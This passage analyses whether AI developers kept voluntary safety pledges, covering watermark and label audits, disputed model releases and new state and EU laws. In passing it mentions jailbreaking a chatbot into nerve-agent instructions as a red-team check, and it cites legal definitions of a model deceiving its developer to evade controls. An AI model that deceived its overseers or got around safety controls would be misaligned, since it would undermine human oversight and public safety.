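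Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. It had expected its thresholds to show clearly when a model became dangerous, but the test results were often ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But those tests did not prove that the risk was high either, and more powerful models were available by the time researchers finished longer studies. Governments had also acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped, and it doubted that any company could meet the strictest security standards alone.

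Anthropic mainly argued that if it paused while less careful companies continued, those companies would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive said that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

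Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If it clearly leads its competitors, it will delay until it either builds a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risks or loses its lead. If all competitors with such models have strong safeguards, it will delay until its own are at least as good. Neither promise applies if a careless competitor is close behind, which is the situation that originally worried Anthropic. In version 3.1, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, but this is not a commitment that outsiders can hold it to. METR's index also lists a version 3.4.

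#### What the critics replied

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi writes that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and asks why any other company should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute called the industry's retreat from pause pledges a "moving goalpost", and the institute urged Anthropic to reverse its change.

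Williams and Freund were also critical at first. They argued that a company that breaks a clear promise to pause attracts far more scrutiny than one that publishes a report admitting high risks and releases the model anyway. They also argued that an actual pause would have been a credible warning to governments. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they came to prefer an honest statement of its limits to a promise it would not keep.

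They also said the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because reaching one could force the company to pause or to pay for very costly safeguards. A Risk Report lets the company acknowledge a danger without having to stop work. This is an advantage only if the reports are candid, and Anthropic still writes them and decides what to leave out.

The charge that Anthropic broke its word is only partly fair. The promise had conditions, as anyone who read the footnote could see. But many people took it as binding, and Anthropic's own public description of the policy encouraged that reading. Williams and Freund fault the company for not correcting them.

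#### Revisions at other companies

The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or cancelled pledges to pause unilaterally. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 lets it adjust its safeguards in response to what other developers release. It may do so only if the change does not increase the overall risk of severe harm, OpenAI acknowledges the change publicly, and its safeguards remain more protective than those of the other developers. This is narrower than a general right to follow competitors, though OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the conditions.

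In version 2.0 of its framework, from early 2025, Google DeepMind said its adoption of the safeguards might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. Version 3.0 went further by allowing the company to consider how much risk a model adds compared with competitors' models when deciding whether to release it. If every company reasons this way, the rest can use one company's weak safeguards as an excuse for their own.

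By mid-2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind had expressed support for a pause. But the Future of Life Institute noted that none had offered to pause first. They wanted several leading companies, including Chinese ones, to stop at the same time on terms everyone could verify, and they had not specified what would start or end a pause.

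#### Whether the revisions fit the Seoul text

Anthropic explained its reasons publicly and at length, as the Seoul text requires when a company changes its approach. It is less clear that the new policy is consistent with the promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks exceed the company's thresholds, which has no exception for careless competitors. Anthropic could reply that the text allows thresholds based on "other relevant risk factors", and that competitors' behaviour is one. But if a company can raise its threshold whenever a competitor takes more risk, the threshold does little to limit the danger.

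Google DeepMind and xAI have a weaker case that they met the duty to explain changes to their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues found that both had made theirs less specific or less firm in 2025 without clear justification. Google DeepMind, for example, replaced the names of three internal councils that oversaw its framework with the phrase "appropriate governance function". The companies may have had good reasons for such changes, but the Seoul text required them to give those reasons.

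## What tests of products and platforms found

The clause on marking AI-generated content is the easiest of the three to check without a company's help. A researcher can generate a picture, inspect the file for marks, and post it on a social network to see whether a label appears. Such tests have found that signatories' image generators usually mark their pictures, but social networks often do not label them for viewers.

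### Marks in the files

In *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) examined 50 widely used image generators, from ChatGPT to small phone apps. They made at least two images with each, including one from an obvious deepfake prompt, usually a request for a photograph of Donald Trump at McDonald's. They counted metadata, an invisible watermark or a digital fingerprint as a machine-readable mark if they could detect it or if the provider's documentation mentioned it.

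By this measure, 19 of the 50 generators marked their images, though five of those marked only some. Four generators always added a visible label, and another five added one that users could avoid, for example by paying.

Five of the 50 were White House signatories' own tools: ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Adobe's Firefly, Microsoft's Bing Image Creator and Stability AI's DreamStudio. All five marked their images, compared with 14 of the other 45. The pledge may not be the reason, though. Rijsbosch and colleagues suggest that large companies also want to keep AI-generated images from polluting their own platforms and training data. Midjourney, which signed none of the three pledges, marked its images too.

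Two Seoul signatories, Mistral AI and xAI, did the same. The Future of Life Institute later found no watermarking at xAI. But xAI's images carried metadata in this study, and its images and videos carried Content Credentials in a September 2026 test, so xAI has done more under this clause than the institute's finding suggests.

Watermarks were often missing when someone else ran a signatory's model. Images from Stability AI's DreamStudio had an invisible watermark, but the researchers found none in images from the company's models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Hugging Face supplied the page where users typed their prompts, so Stability AI could argue that the images did not come from its own system.

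### Labels on social networks

For *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), Washington Post reporters posted one video from OpenAI's Sora after confirming that it carried Content Credentials. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, ran two larger audits and described the second in *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*. In the newest test, reported in *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) uploaded 17 files from ten generators and checked for automatic labels after 24 hours.

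| Test | Sample | Platforms owned by White House signatories | Posts with a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post, 2025 | One video on eight platforms | 4 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts on five platforms | 3 of 5 | 169 (33%) |
| Indicator, March 2026 | Over 200 images and videos on five platforms | 3 of 5 | LinkedIn and Pinterest 67%, YouTube about 50%, TikTok about a third, Instagram 14% |
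| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | 59 uploads on four platforms | 2 of 4 | 36 (61%) |

Only YouTube labelled the Post's video, placing the words "Altered or synthetic content" in a description that viewers had to open.

The tests used different files, so the percentages don't show a reliable trend. But Indicator's two audits covered the same five platforms, and all except Instagram improved. Instagram then labelled 14 of 17 files in September 2026, after labelling 15 of 105 images in March. The later sample is small and came from one account, but the gap is large enough to suggest a real change.

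A missing label doesn't show that a platform broke a pledge, because the White House clause applies only to the company whose model made the content, and the Munich accord had expired before these tests. David Evan Harris, who helped write California's law on AI transparency, told Indicator that its results confirmed that these companies' voluntary commitments "cannot be taken seriously". That is fair if he meant the platforms' own promises to label AI content, but less fair to the White House pledge, in which no company promised that viewers would see a label on Instagram.

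### Why marked files went unlabelled

Some labels were missing because companies write and read metadata in different ways. *AI disclosure on social media* (2026), from the news industry standards body IPTC, explains the pattern in Indicator's second audit. Meta put a plain metadata tag in its images, while Google and OpenAI used two different versions of Content Credentials. LinkedIn read Content Credentials but not Meta's tag, and Instagram apparently did the reverse. Pinterest read both, except for Google's more complex version of Content Credentials. The same Meta image could therefore get a label on Pinterest but not on LinkedIn.

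Meta sat on C2PA's steering committee but was not adding Content Credentials to its own images. Its plain metadata tag still arguably satisfied the White House clause. The clause could have closed this gap by requiring a common format, or both kinds of metadata, as IPTC recommends.

Andy Parsons, who works on content authenticity at Adobe, told Indicator that many platforms read Content Credentials but sometimes use them only internally and show users nothing.

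The September 2026 test included tools from four White House signatories and from xAI. All nine files from these tools carried machine-readable marks. The table shows how many each platform labelled.

| Tool | Marks in the files | Instagram | TikTok | X | YouTube (video only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adobe | Content Credentials | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 1 |
| Google Gemini | Content Credentials and SynthID | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 |
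| Meta AI | Plain metadata | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | No video |
| OpenAI | Content Credentials; SynthID on the image | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 |
| xAI's Grok | Content Credentials | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 |

The four platforms labeled 17 of 24 uploads from the White House signatories' tools and 19 of 35 from the other six tools, including Grok. All four labeled Google's files, but TikTok and YouTube labeled none of OpenAI's. OpenAI had marked both of its files, so the failure there came from the platforms or from a mismatch between formats.

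### False claims and narrow ones

Tests contradicted some companies' claims. OpenAI stated that all Sora videos embed Content Credentials, but The Washington Post reported in 2025 that the version for software developers did not add them. The online post *OpenAI does not appear to be applying watermarks honestly* and The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* each describe a user's test in which some saved copies had credentials and others did not. These tests were small, but a single counterexample disproves a claim about "all" videos, so OpenAI's claim seems to have been false as worded. By September 2026, a video that Rijsbosch and colleagues made with OpenAI's developer tool did carry the credentials.

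Meta's claim about its newer watermark, Content Seal, was too broad. When Meta launched its Muse Image generator in July 2026, it said the watermark would remain intact after cropping, compression, resizing or screenshots (Yildirim, 2026, *Meta's AI Detector Can't Detect Images It Generated Itself, Report Finds*). *Meta AI image detector fails to identify some of its own cropped* (Vyas and Davis, 2026), a Reuters analysis, reports a test of 40 images from the generator. Meta's detector recognised all the originals but missed 55 percent of them after cropping. Meta replied that the detector was a preview and that heavy cropping may destroy the signal. An outsider can't tell whether the watermark was gone or the detector was too weak to find it.

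TikTok was slow to keep its May 2024 promise to automatically label content that carried Content Credentials from other companies' tools. Fortune (2024) named OpenAI's among those tools. In October 2025 Indicator found that TikTok labelled videos from its own tool but no other AI videos. A year later TikTok labelled files from Google and xAI, but still not those from OpenAI.

Other claims are true but less informative than they seem. OpenAI called the Content Credentials on its Sora videos an "industry standard signature". The Post's video did carry one, but all eight platforms stripped it, so people who saw the video there could not have used it. Meta's claim is more cautious still. Its help pages, quoted in *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), promise a label on images "if Meta's systems detect they were AI-generated". Meta could keep that promise while detecting almost nothing,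 so Instagram did not break it by labeling 15 of 105 images.

Outsiders could not check some claims. In 2025 OpenAI said it could detect invisible marks in Sora videos "with high accuracy", but it did not share the detector.

One test supported Google's claim that Gemini can recognise images made by Google's own generator. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, gave Gemini five images from Google's generator without their visible watermarks, and Gemini recognised all five. At the time, OpenAI and xAI did not claim that their chatbots could do this, so NewsGuard did not test them on it.

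For *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*, the publication Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS looked for detectors at 13 companies in August 2026, including the White House signatories Adobe, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Seven appeared to have no dedicated public detector. Among the others, only one company's detector recognised every test image from its own generator.

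### Which marks last

When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their files again from the four platforms in September 2026, most of the original metadata was gone, but Google's and OpenAI's detectors could still find their signals. This supports OpenAI's decision to add SynthID to its images.

The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) lists Google's image watermark as surviving more than 99 percent of common edits, but concludes that no watermark is secure against a determined attacker who knows how the system works. A watermark is therefore more useful against careless reposting than against a skilled forger.

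These results do not show whose watermark is strongest, because the testers used different edits. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) points out that there is no standard test of robustness, so a company can use a weak watermark and still claim to follow the policy. The White House clause does not set a test either. Meta could therefore argue that its watermark is "robust" because the detector recognised every unedited image, and a critic could cite the results for cropped images to argue that it is not.

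### Labels on real posts

Upload tests are easier for platforms than ordinary posts, because the researchers upload fresh files and do not try to hide anything. Rijsbosch and colleagues therefore also collected 10,722 public posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in August 2026 and examined 500 of them by hand. Among the 400 found through search terms such as "war", "police" and "migrants", they identified 43 deepfakes, of which only 14 (33 percent) had a platform label. Posts found through terms such as "deepfake" had labels more often, perhaps because people who mention AI in a caption are also more willing to disclose it.

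The 33 percent is a poor measure of whether signatories kept their promises. Nobody knows which tools made the 43 deepfakes, and some may have come from generators that don't mark their output. The researchers also counted a post as AI-generated only if they saw clear signs of it, so they may have missed the most convincing fakes. Platforms can remove harmful content instead of labelling it. Almost all the decisions Instagram reported to a European database about content tagged as synthetic media were to remove it or show it to fewer people.

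### What outsiders cannot test

Outsiders sometimes need the company's help even to check whether content is marked, because they can't detect a secret watermark without the company's detector. The problem is worse for text, which the White House clause does not cover. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) argues that the public has no independent way to weigh companies' assurances about text watermarks against critics' claims.

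Outsiders can only partly check a company's red teaming, by attacking the released model themselves. If a researcher gets a chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent after an hour of trying, the company's testers may have missed the problem, or they may have found it and the company released the model anyway, which the clause allows. If the researcher fails, the company may have tested the model thoroughly, or it may have done little testing and copied a safeguard that works. Neither result shows who tested the model before release, how independent they were or which risks they covered.

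Such attacks are still useful for checking specific statements. If a developer reports in a system card that a model refuses nearly all requests about nerve agents, outsiders can send it similar requests and count the refusals. But they usually can't repeat tests that were run with the model's safeguards removed. Models that anyone can download are a partial exception, since researchers can study and modify them.

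No comparable test exists for information sharing, because a private warning leaves no recognisable trace in a product. A researcher could try reporting a flaw to one signatory and watching whether its competitors fixed the same flaw. But a competitor might find the flaw by itself, or receive the warning and decide not to act. To tell these cases apart, the researcher would need records from the sender or the recipient, such as the emails from Services Australia that showed when OpenAI had reported the Medicare breach.

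## Releases where firms and critics disagreed about compliance

In several cases, critics accused a company of breaking a pledge by the way it released a model, and the company replied that it had kept its word. The two sides mostly agreed on the facts but disagreed about what a few words meant, because the pledges, or the governments that announced them, had left those words undefined.

| Word | Where it occurs | What it leaves open |
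|---|---|---|
| "Release" | White House clauses on red teaming and public reports | Whether a trial version open to the public counts |
| "Significant" | White House clause on public reports | Whether an updated or specialised version needs its own report |
| "Frontier" | Scope of the July 2023 White House text and the Seoul text | Which models a new one must match or beat |
| "Before" | Seoul commitment to assess risks; British accounts of the 2023 Bletchley Park summit | How long before, and who must have finished testing |

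These disputes are not a representative sample of releases. They became public because employees talked to reporters or campaigners chose a target, and most concern a few famous companies. In 2025, for example, the campaign group PauseAI organised a letter against Google. Its British director, Joseph Miller, told TIME that the group was also worried about other companies but had focused on Google because of its proximity (Google DeepMind is based in London). Readers can use these cases to see how companies argue about a clause, but not to estimate how often companies break their pledges.

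### One week of tests for GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024. Two months later, a Washington Post investigation, reprinted in the Sun Journal, reported that the company had invited staff to a launch party before it began testing the model for catastrophic risks. Three people familiar with the matter said that members of the safety team had felt pressure to hurry the tests because OpenAI's leaders had already set a launch date, and one of the three said, "We basically failed at the process."

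OpenAI did not deny that the tests took only a week. A member of the team responsible for them called the schedule "squeezed" but thought the time was sufficient. The team had spent the previous weeks on practice runs and had testers ready in several cities. It had also agreed with the company's leaders that, if the results were alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested. A spokesperson said that OpenAI "didn't cut corners" and had complied with the White House pledge through extensive internal and external tests.

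OpenAI was right about the wording, since the red-teaming clause sets no minimum number of hours and no deadline, so a week is enough. Transformer cited the episode as an example of weak implementation. Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher who tracks AI companies' safety work, told Transformer that most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments. The week covered only the tests under OpenAI's own safety framework. The company later told the Brennan Center that more than 70 outside experts had red-teamed GPT-4o, and that work may well have taken longer.

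The critics had a better case if the promise is read as the White House described it, as a commitment to ensure products were safe before release. OpenAI had warned its Safety Advisory Group, which advises leadership on risks, that there would be little time to analyse the test results. Tests protect the public only if someone can study the results and still stop the launch. The fallback plan suggests that OpenAI could have changed course, but the plan depended on a small group spotting a problem quickly.

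The pledge could have required companies to give test results to whoever approves the launch a set number of days beforehand, and to publish both dates. Critics could then have checked the dates without relying on anonymous employees. A minimum testing period would be a cruder remedy, since a minor update may need less time than a new flagship model. An OpenAI representative said the team had concluded, "Let's not do it again," and the company promised to allow more time in future.

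### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the "experimental" label

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card. The timeline below combines accounts from TIME, PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, and Nolan's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (2025).

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 25 March | Google released the model as "experimental" |
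| By 3 April | Google had opened it to all free users of Gemini and said it had run safety tests, but had published no results |
| 16 April | Google released a "preview" version and a short model card |
| 28 April | Google added 17 pages on specific tests and mentioned outside testers without naming them |
| Late June | A longer technical report appeared |
| 29 August | UK politicians published their letter, and TIME reported the names of three outside testers |

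The White House pledge calls for a public report on each "new significant" public release within scope, covering the safety evaluations and the results of adversarial testing. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, thought Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost certainly within scope, since Google said the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". In Seoul, Google had also agreed to assess a model's risks before deploying it and to explain whether and how outsiders, including governments, were involved.

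#### What each side argued

Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, said on 3 April that there was no safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro because the release was "experimental". Doshi said Google would collect feedback, improve the model and publish a model card at the production launch. When the card appeared, Google called any suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate", according to *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025).

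Sixty politicians disagreed in PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), addressed to the head of Google DeepMind. They argued that a model anyone on the internet can use is "deployed in every meaningful sense", whatever the company calls it. PauseAI's website now lists 63 signatories.

The politicians were right that calling the release experimental did not exempt it from the White House clause. The clause covers public releases, not only production launches, and Google had offered the model to hundreds of millions of people within days. The politicians had a weaker case on timing, because neither pledge sets a deadline for publishing a report. Google would have had a better defense if it had pointed this out instead of relying on the experimental label.

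PauseAI made a similar distinction in its background document, arguing that the late report broke only the "spirit" of the Seoul commitment to assess risks before deployment. That seems fair, because the commitment concerns testing, and Google said it had tested the model before release. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, suspected from the thin model card that the tests were unfinished. He also suggested that Google might instead have decided to hold back results until the model reached all users.

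PauseAI considered it an explicit breach that Google did not disclose whether governments had tested the model, even after Fortune's reporters asked. This is the strongest part of the complaint, but Google could still argue that the Seoul text sets no deadline for this disclosure and doesn't clearly require a separate one for each model.

Google answered in August, telling TIME that its models undergo checks "including by UK AISI", the British institute, as part of their development, and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". It also said that the institute had received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the March release. Someone who read only the first statement would probably have assumed that the institute had access to the model before the public did.

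#### How a label postpones a duty

If a company's duty to report starts at the production launch, the company decides when that duty begins. It can offer a model to everyone as an experiment, rename it a preview, and publish its test results only with the final version. People who use the model in the meantime face much the same risks. PauseAI describes the April preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro as essentially the same model as the experimental version. *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* (Hersey, 2025) reports civil society groups' complaint that Google's new way of releasing models let it fall short of its commitments.

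A company can honestly call a release a trial if, for example, it lets a few thousand people try an unfinished model. A full report on a version that will change next week would soon be out of date. This defence weakens as the number of users grows, and it no longer applied once Google had opened the model to all free users.

Google also said it would publish its fuller safety report "once per model family". Bankston worried that versions adapted for tasks such as coding or cybersecurity would then get no separate results, although they can behave very differently from the original model. Google could reply that such a version is not a new "significant" release, and the White House text does not define the word.

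The British government, which had helped to secure the Seoul pledge, did not settle the dispute. In *Google*, a reply to a July 2025 parliamentary question about the company's compliance, the minister Feryal Clark (2025) said that the government expected all signatories "to stand by their agreements". She did not say whether Google had done so.

The politicians asked Google to define deployment as the moment a model becomes publicly accessible and to publish a timeline for its reports. A pledge could meet both requests by making the report due on the first day the public can use the model, whatever the firm calls the release. Under that rule, Google's first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's system card for its Deep Research tool, released in February 2025, would each have been 22 days late.

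### GPT-4.1 and the meaning of "frontier"

OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 and did not plan to publish a system card. A spokesperson said in TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025) that this was because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". According to Kahn and Nolan, OpenAI reasoned that its o3 and o4-mini models, which work through a problem at length before answering, beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks.

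Critics replied that GPT-4.1 was still better than earlier models. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, a policy group, argued that the improvements made a report more important, because a more sophisticated model can pose a higher risk. Kahn and Nolan pointed out that OpenAI had advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, and that its tests of GPT-4o had found some risks, though not enough to make that model unsafe to release. Without a report, outsiders could not tell whether GPT-4.1's risks were high enough to make it unsafe.

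The July 2023 White House text almost certainly covered GPT-4.1 if "frontier" meant the most capable models available that month. If the frontier changes as new models come out, OpenAI had a good argument that GPT-4.1 fell outside the text. The company's own examples of more capable models, o3 and o4-mini, were imperfect because they came out two days after GPT-4.1. But Gemini 2.5 Pro was already available, and PauseAI considered it arguably the most capable model any company had released. Gemini's capability therefore supported OpenAI's case for an exemption, while making it harder for Google to claim one for Gemini itself.

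OpenAI can make a similar defence based on the Seoul text. But a new model can add risk even if it isn't a frontier model. TechCrunch noted that GPT-4.1 made substantial gains in speed and efficiency, which could make its abilities available to more people.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, accepted that companies could decide when to publish a system card, because the commitments were voluntary. But before the 2023 summit in Britain, OpenAI had called system cards "a key part" of its approach to accountability. Readers of that statement could reasonably have expected a system card for GPT-4.1, although the statement was OpenAI's own and not part of a shared pledge.

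The pledge could have avoided the argument by requiring a report on every new public model, but allowing a shorter one when the company had already reported on a stronger model. The short report would name the stronger model and show that the new one is less capable in each dangerous area. For GPT-4.1, OpenAI's report might have been a few pages long, and it would have answered Kahn and Nolan's question.

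### Whether firms promised Britain early access

The longest-running dispute is over a promise whose exact terms may never have been written down. In June 2023 Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give the government "early or priority access" to their models. The Next Web reported in *UK's 'early access' to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) that it was unclear what the firms had agreed to share.

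That November, Sunak hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) announced a "landmark agreement" between governments and companies to work together on testing new models "before they are released". A week later, in *Update on the AI Safety Summit*, the technology minister, Scully (2023), welcomed "commitments" from companies to let Britain's new AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) test their models before deployment.

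The published text of the session is much weaker than the government's summary. In the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the companies and governments recognised the importance of collaborating on tests and acknowledged that governments should make sure tests take place before and after deployment. No company agreed in that text to give the British institute a particular model, or to do so by a particular date. The White House pledge was also weaker than its summary.

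By the following spring, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had released models without first sharing them with the institute, and only Google DeepMind had given it early access, according to a Center for AI Safety newsletter citing Politico. In April 2024 Greg Clark, chair of the House of Commons committee on science and technology, asked whether the institute had received access to upcoming models "as was agreed at Bletchley Park", according to Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2024). His committee later said it was "concerned" by suggestions that companies had withheld models, Computer Weekly reported. The committee wanted the next government to identify any developer that had refused access, according to Rowe's *MPs on AI*.

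The companies could point to the published text in their defense, while the critics had to rely on what Sunak and his ministers said about it, and perhaps on private assurances. TIME reported that Sunak had persuaded the heads of leading AI companies to grant his government access before release. He probably received some assurance, and a company that thought he had overstated it had good reason to correct him at the time. But outsiders do not know which models the assurance covered, how early the institute was to receive them, or what its staff could do with them. It is fair to say that the companies disappointed an expectation, but not that they broke a written commitment.

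A usable clause would have named the institute, the models covered, the kind of access and a minimum number of days before release. The British government could have included one in the Seoul commitments, which it announced in May 2024, weeks after Clark's question, but they leave outside evaluations to each company's judgement.

#### The dispute returns in 2026

In January 2026 the government was asked in Parliament whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute early access to their latest models, as Google DeepMind had with Gemini 3. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), declined to say, citing commercial and security sensitivities. The government may have good reasons for discretion, but its silence makes it hard for others to check which companies provide access.

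In September, Anthropic decided to release Mythos 5.1 without testing by the UK AI Security Institute. It was the first time the company had bypassed the institute, according to Jones's *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (2026). That claim conflicts with the Center for AI Safety's account of 2024, which included Anthropic among the companies that had not shared models before deployment. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that the decision raised fears in Britain that only Washington would get to review advanced models.

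The White House wanted to review new models first, which probably explains much of what happened. A senior American official told Politico that the aim was to secure US systems before companies shared the models with partners, according to Stan. Anthropic had said it was working with the US government to extend access to international partners.

The published texts give Britain little basis for an objection. The Bletchley statement gives each government a role in ensuring that outsiders test models developed in its country, and the Seoul commitments mention home governments among those who should receive information too sensitive to publish. For Anthropic and OpenAI, that is the US government. Even a clause promising Britain access "before release" would have allowed the US to get access first, as long as British testers received the model in time.

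In October, after talks with the US, Narayan announced that the institute would keep its early access after all (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). He was "very confident" that it could test the latest models, but he would not promise that the arrangement would last, because Britain was relying on "someone else's technology".

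## How later laws reworded the duties, and how a pledge could be redrafted

Later laws define some of the disputed words and set dates where the pledges had none. Laws in California and the European Union already apply, and those in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027.

| Law | Subject | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Catastrophic risks from frontier models | In force since 1 January 2026 |
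| New York RAISE Act | Catastrophic risks from frontier models | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Catastrophic risks from frontier models | Takes effect on 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits start in 2028 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Documentation, copyright and severe risks | Applies since 2 August 2025; enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, marking | AI-generated content, including text | Applies since 2 August 2026 |
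| California AI Transparency Act | AI-generated images, video and audio | Applies since 2 August 2026 |

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). New York's governor signed the first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Under Illinois's law, large developers must file a disclosure statement with the state from 2027, but their duties on safety frameworks and audits start in 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

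The EU's rules on general-purpose models applied for a year before the European Commission could enforce them, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The marking duties began in August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026).

The White House pledge lasts only until regulation replaces it, so a company could now argue that the EU and California rules have ended its promise to mark AI-generated content. The argument is weaker for information sharing, because the new laws cover only a small part of that clause.

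### Outside testing

The three state laws share most of their definitions. They cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and place the heaviest duties on developers of such models whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. Only these large developers can be fined, up to $1 million per violation in California and up to $3 million for repeat violations in the other two states.

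None of the three laws requires a company to red-team a model or hire outside testers. SB 53 (text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) requires a large developer to publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it approaches ten subjects, including the use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks. A company whose framework says it hires outside testers when its managers think this useful could therefore hire none and still comply.

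The pledges set no deadline for such disclosures, but by the day it deploys a new model, a large developer must legally publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

SB 53 would also have settled most of the argument over Gemini 2.5 Pro if the model exceeded the computing threshold. Under the law, a company deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, whatever it calls the release. Google might have cited the exception for access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model, but that argument would be hard to defend for a model open to every free user.

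The computing threshold also provides a numerical test for whether a model is "frontier", which was the point in dispute with GPT-4.1. But outsiders usually can't check the number, because companies often don't publish how much computing they used. SB 53 requires a state department to recommend updates to the definition every year, and to aim for one that people other than the developer can verify.

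New York's wording is slightly more demanding. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles the same ten subjects. A one-sentence answer on outside testing might pass in California but would be easier to challenge in New York. New York's lawmakers also considered requiring third-party audits but left them out of the final law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

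Illinois was the first state to adopt audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

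These rules settle several points about independence that the White House clause left open. But the auditor checks whether the company complied with the law, including whether it followed its own framework. The auditor does not check whether the company's models are safe, so a company with a weak framework could pass every year.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models comes closest to a real duty to use outside testers. Companies can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its first draft promised "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", as quoted in The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models*. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the final code lets a signatory do without outside evaluators if it has already shown that a model is comparably safe,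 or if it can't find qualified evaluators after reasonable efforts.

The second exception is realistic, since METR declined to evaluate GPT-5.5 directly partly because it lacked the capacity. But the exception also helps a company that doesn't look very hard for outside evaluators. When outsiders do test a model, the code entitles them to much better access than the White House clause does, including access to the versions with the fewest safeguards.

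### Incident reports

The state laws name a recipient and set a deadline, which the White House clause on information sharing does not. California gives a developer 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. All three require a warning within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

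The laws also differ on when the reporting period starts. In New York and Illinois, it starts once the company knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. A company there would struggle to justify a delay as OpenAI did in Australia, by saying it wanted to finish investigating first. In California, a company might argue that it has not "discovered" an incident until its investigation ends.

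The laws are stricter than the pledge on timing but cover much less. A critical safety incident generally involves death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. A catastrophic risk means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

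The breach of the Australian Medicare website would probably not have to be reported, because it injured nobody and there is no sign that the agent deceived OpenAI. Even if it did, the report would go to an American state, not to Australia. The laws also do not require a company to warn its competitors about a jailbreak.

One new duty goes further than the pledge. Large developers must send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. Officials could learn about a danger before the public has access to the model.

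The public will see little of this directly, since incident reports are exempt from the states' public records laws. But California must publish anonymised totals every year from January 2027, which is more than the Frontier Model Forum publishes about its members' warnings.

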